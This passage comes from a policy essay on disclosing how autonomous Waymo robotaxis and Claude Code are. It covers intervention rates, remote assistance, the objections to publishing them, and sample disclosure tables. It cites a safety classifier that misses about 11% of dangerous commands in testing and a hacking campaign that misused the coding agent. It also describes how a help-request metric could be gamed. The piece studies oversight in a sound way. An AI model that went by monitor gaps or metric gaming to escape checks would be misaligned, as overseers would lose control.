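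People also have to believe what they are told, and in the Connect 4 experiment, few of those told the truth about their robot clearly did. Overall, the trials support telling people exactly what they must do themselves. They offer much less support for short labels about what the machine does, and none shows that publishing an intervention rate improves anyone's judgment.

### Three objections

Some companies object that intervention rates are trade secrets. Waymo and May Mobility told Senator Markey's office that theirs were "confidential business information", according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. A detailed log could help a competitor by revealing which junctions cause problems for a company's cars. A fleet-wide rate reveals much less, and companies testing in California published theirs for about a decade. As a compromise on the details,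 the California DMV's new regulations let a company redact confidential information if it identifies and justifies what it removes. A regulator could see the full log while the public sees the total.

A more serious objection is that publishing the rate of help requests would reward companies for withholding help. Suppose one robotaxi fleet requests help 3,000 times in 10,000 trips and makes two dangerous mistakes, while another requests help 300 times in as many trips and makes 12. The second fleet would look ten times as independent, and its owner would have little reason to let the cars ask more often. Waymo's cars send requests even when they could continue without an answer, and a simple count would make this caution look like a lack of autonomy.

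Any disclosure of such a rate should also give crashes, traffic violations and immobilisations over the same trips, and the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. A company that suppressed requests would then risk worse figures on these other measures. Some incentive to suppress requests would remain, because a rare disaster might not appear in the figures for years. A regulator should therefore also examine a random sample of cases in which the car was uncertain but did not ask for help.

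The third objection is that software updates soon make a disclosure wrong, which is true of any label without a date. Most new users would have read in a July 2026 description of Claude Code that they approved actions themselves, but by late August a classifier was approving them by default on several plans. A disclosure should therefore name the software version and carry an expiry date. The developer should also replace it whenever an update changes who decides or checks something, even if the product's name and level stay the same. Most updates don't make such changes, so the burden would be modest.

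### Two model disclosures

The drafts below use only public figures. The first is for Waymo's robotaxis.

| Waymo's US robotaxis | Public information |
|---|---|
| Tasks done alone | The car steers, brakes, accelerates and watches the road, including while it waits for advice |
| Human roles | About 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide answer questions and suggest paths for about 3,000 cars. Other staff retrieve stuck cars |
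| Remote driving | Trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph. Waymo said it had never used this outside training |
| Requests for help per 1,000 rides | Not published |
| Requests a person answered, per 1,000 rides | Not published |
| Share of answers that changed what the car did | Not published |
| Share of answers that were wrong | Not published |
| Worst cases | January 2026: a car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. December 2025: 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during a power cut |
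| Date | Staffing and fleet figures from early 2026. No expiry date |

The second draft is for Claude Code.

| Claude Code | Public information |
|---|---|
| Tasks done alone | Makes about 80% of decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change |
| Human roles | Users set the task, make about 70% of planning decisions and can interrupt |
| Who checks each action | A classifier by default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can choose another setting |
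| Interruptions per 100 turns | About 5 for newer users and 9 for experienced ones, before the classifier became the default. Later rate not published |
| Dangerous commands the classifier misses | 11% in Anthropic's test. Rate in ordinary use not published |
| Longest work without a pause | One turn in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026. Figure for sessions with no user present not published |
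| Worst cases | Hackers used it against about 30 organisations in a campaign reported in November 2025. Worst accidental damage in ordinary use not published |
| Date | Usage figures from October 2025 to April 2026, default setting from August 2026. No expiry date |

Waymo's draft has no intervention rate, and the rate in Claude Code's draft is out of date because users who no longer approve each action may interrupt more or less often. Both companies presumably have the missing figures or could collect them, so a regulator could fill most of the gaps without creating a new measure.

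Requiring either format before testing it would be unwise. Researchers could ask several hundred people how often a person helps the system, who checks its actions and what the user has to do. They would then show the full disclosure to one group, a short label such as "Level 4" to a second and nothing to a third, and repeat the questions immediately and again after a month of use. With about 93 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 70%. The researchers should count overestimates and underestimates separately, because a disclosure that convinced everyone that a remote driver was steering would reduce overestimates of autonomy but still leave people wrong. They would also need the missing figures from the company to know which answers are correct.
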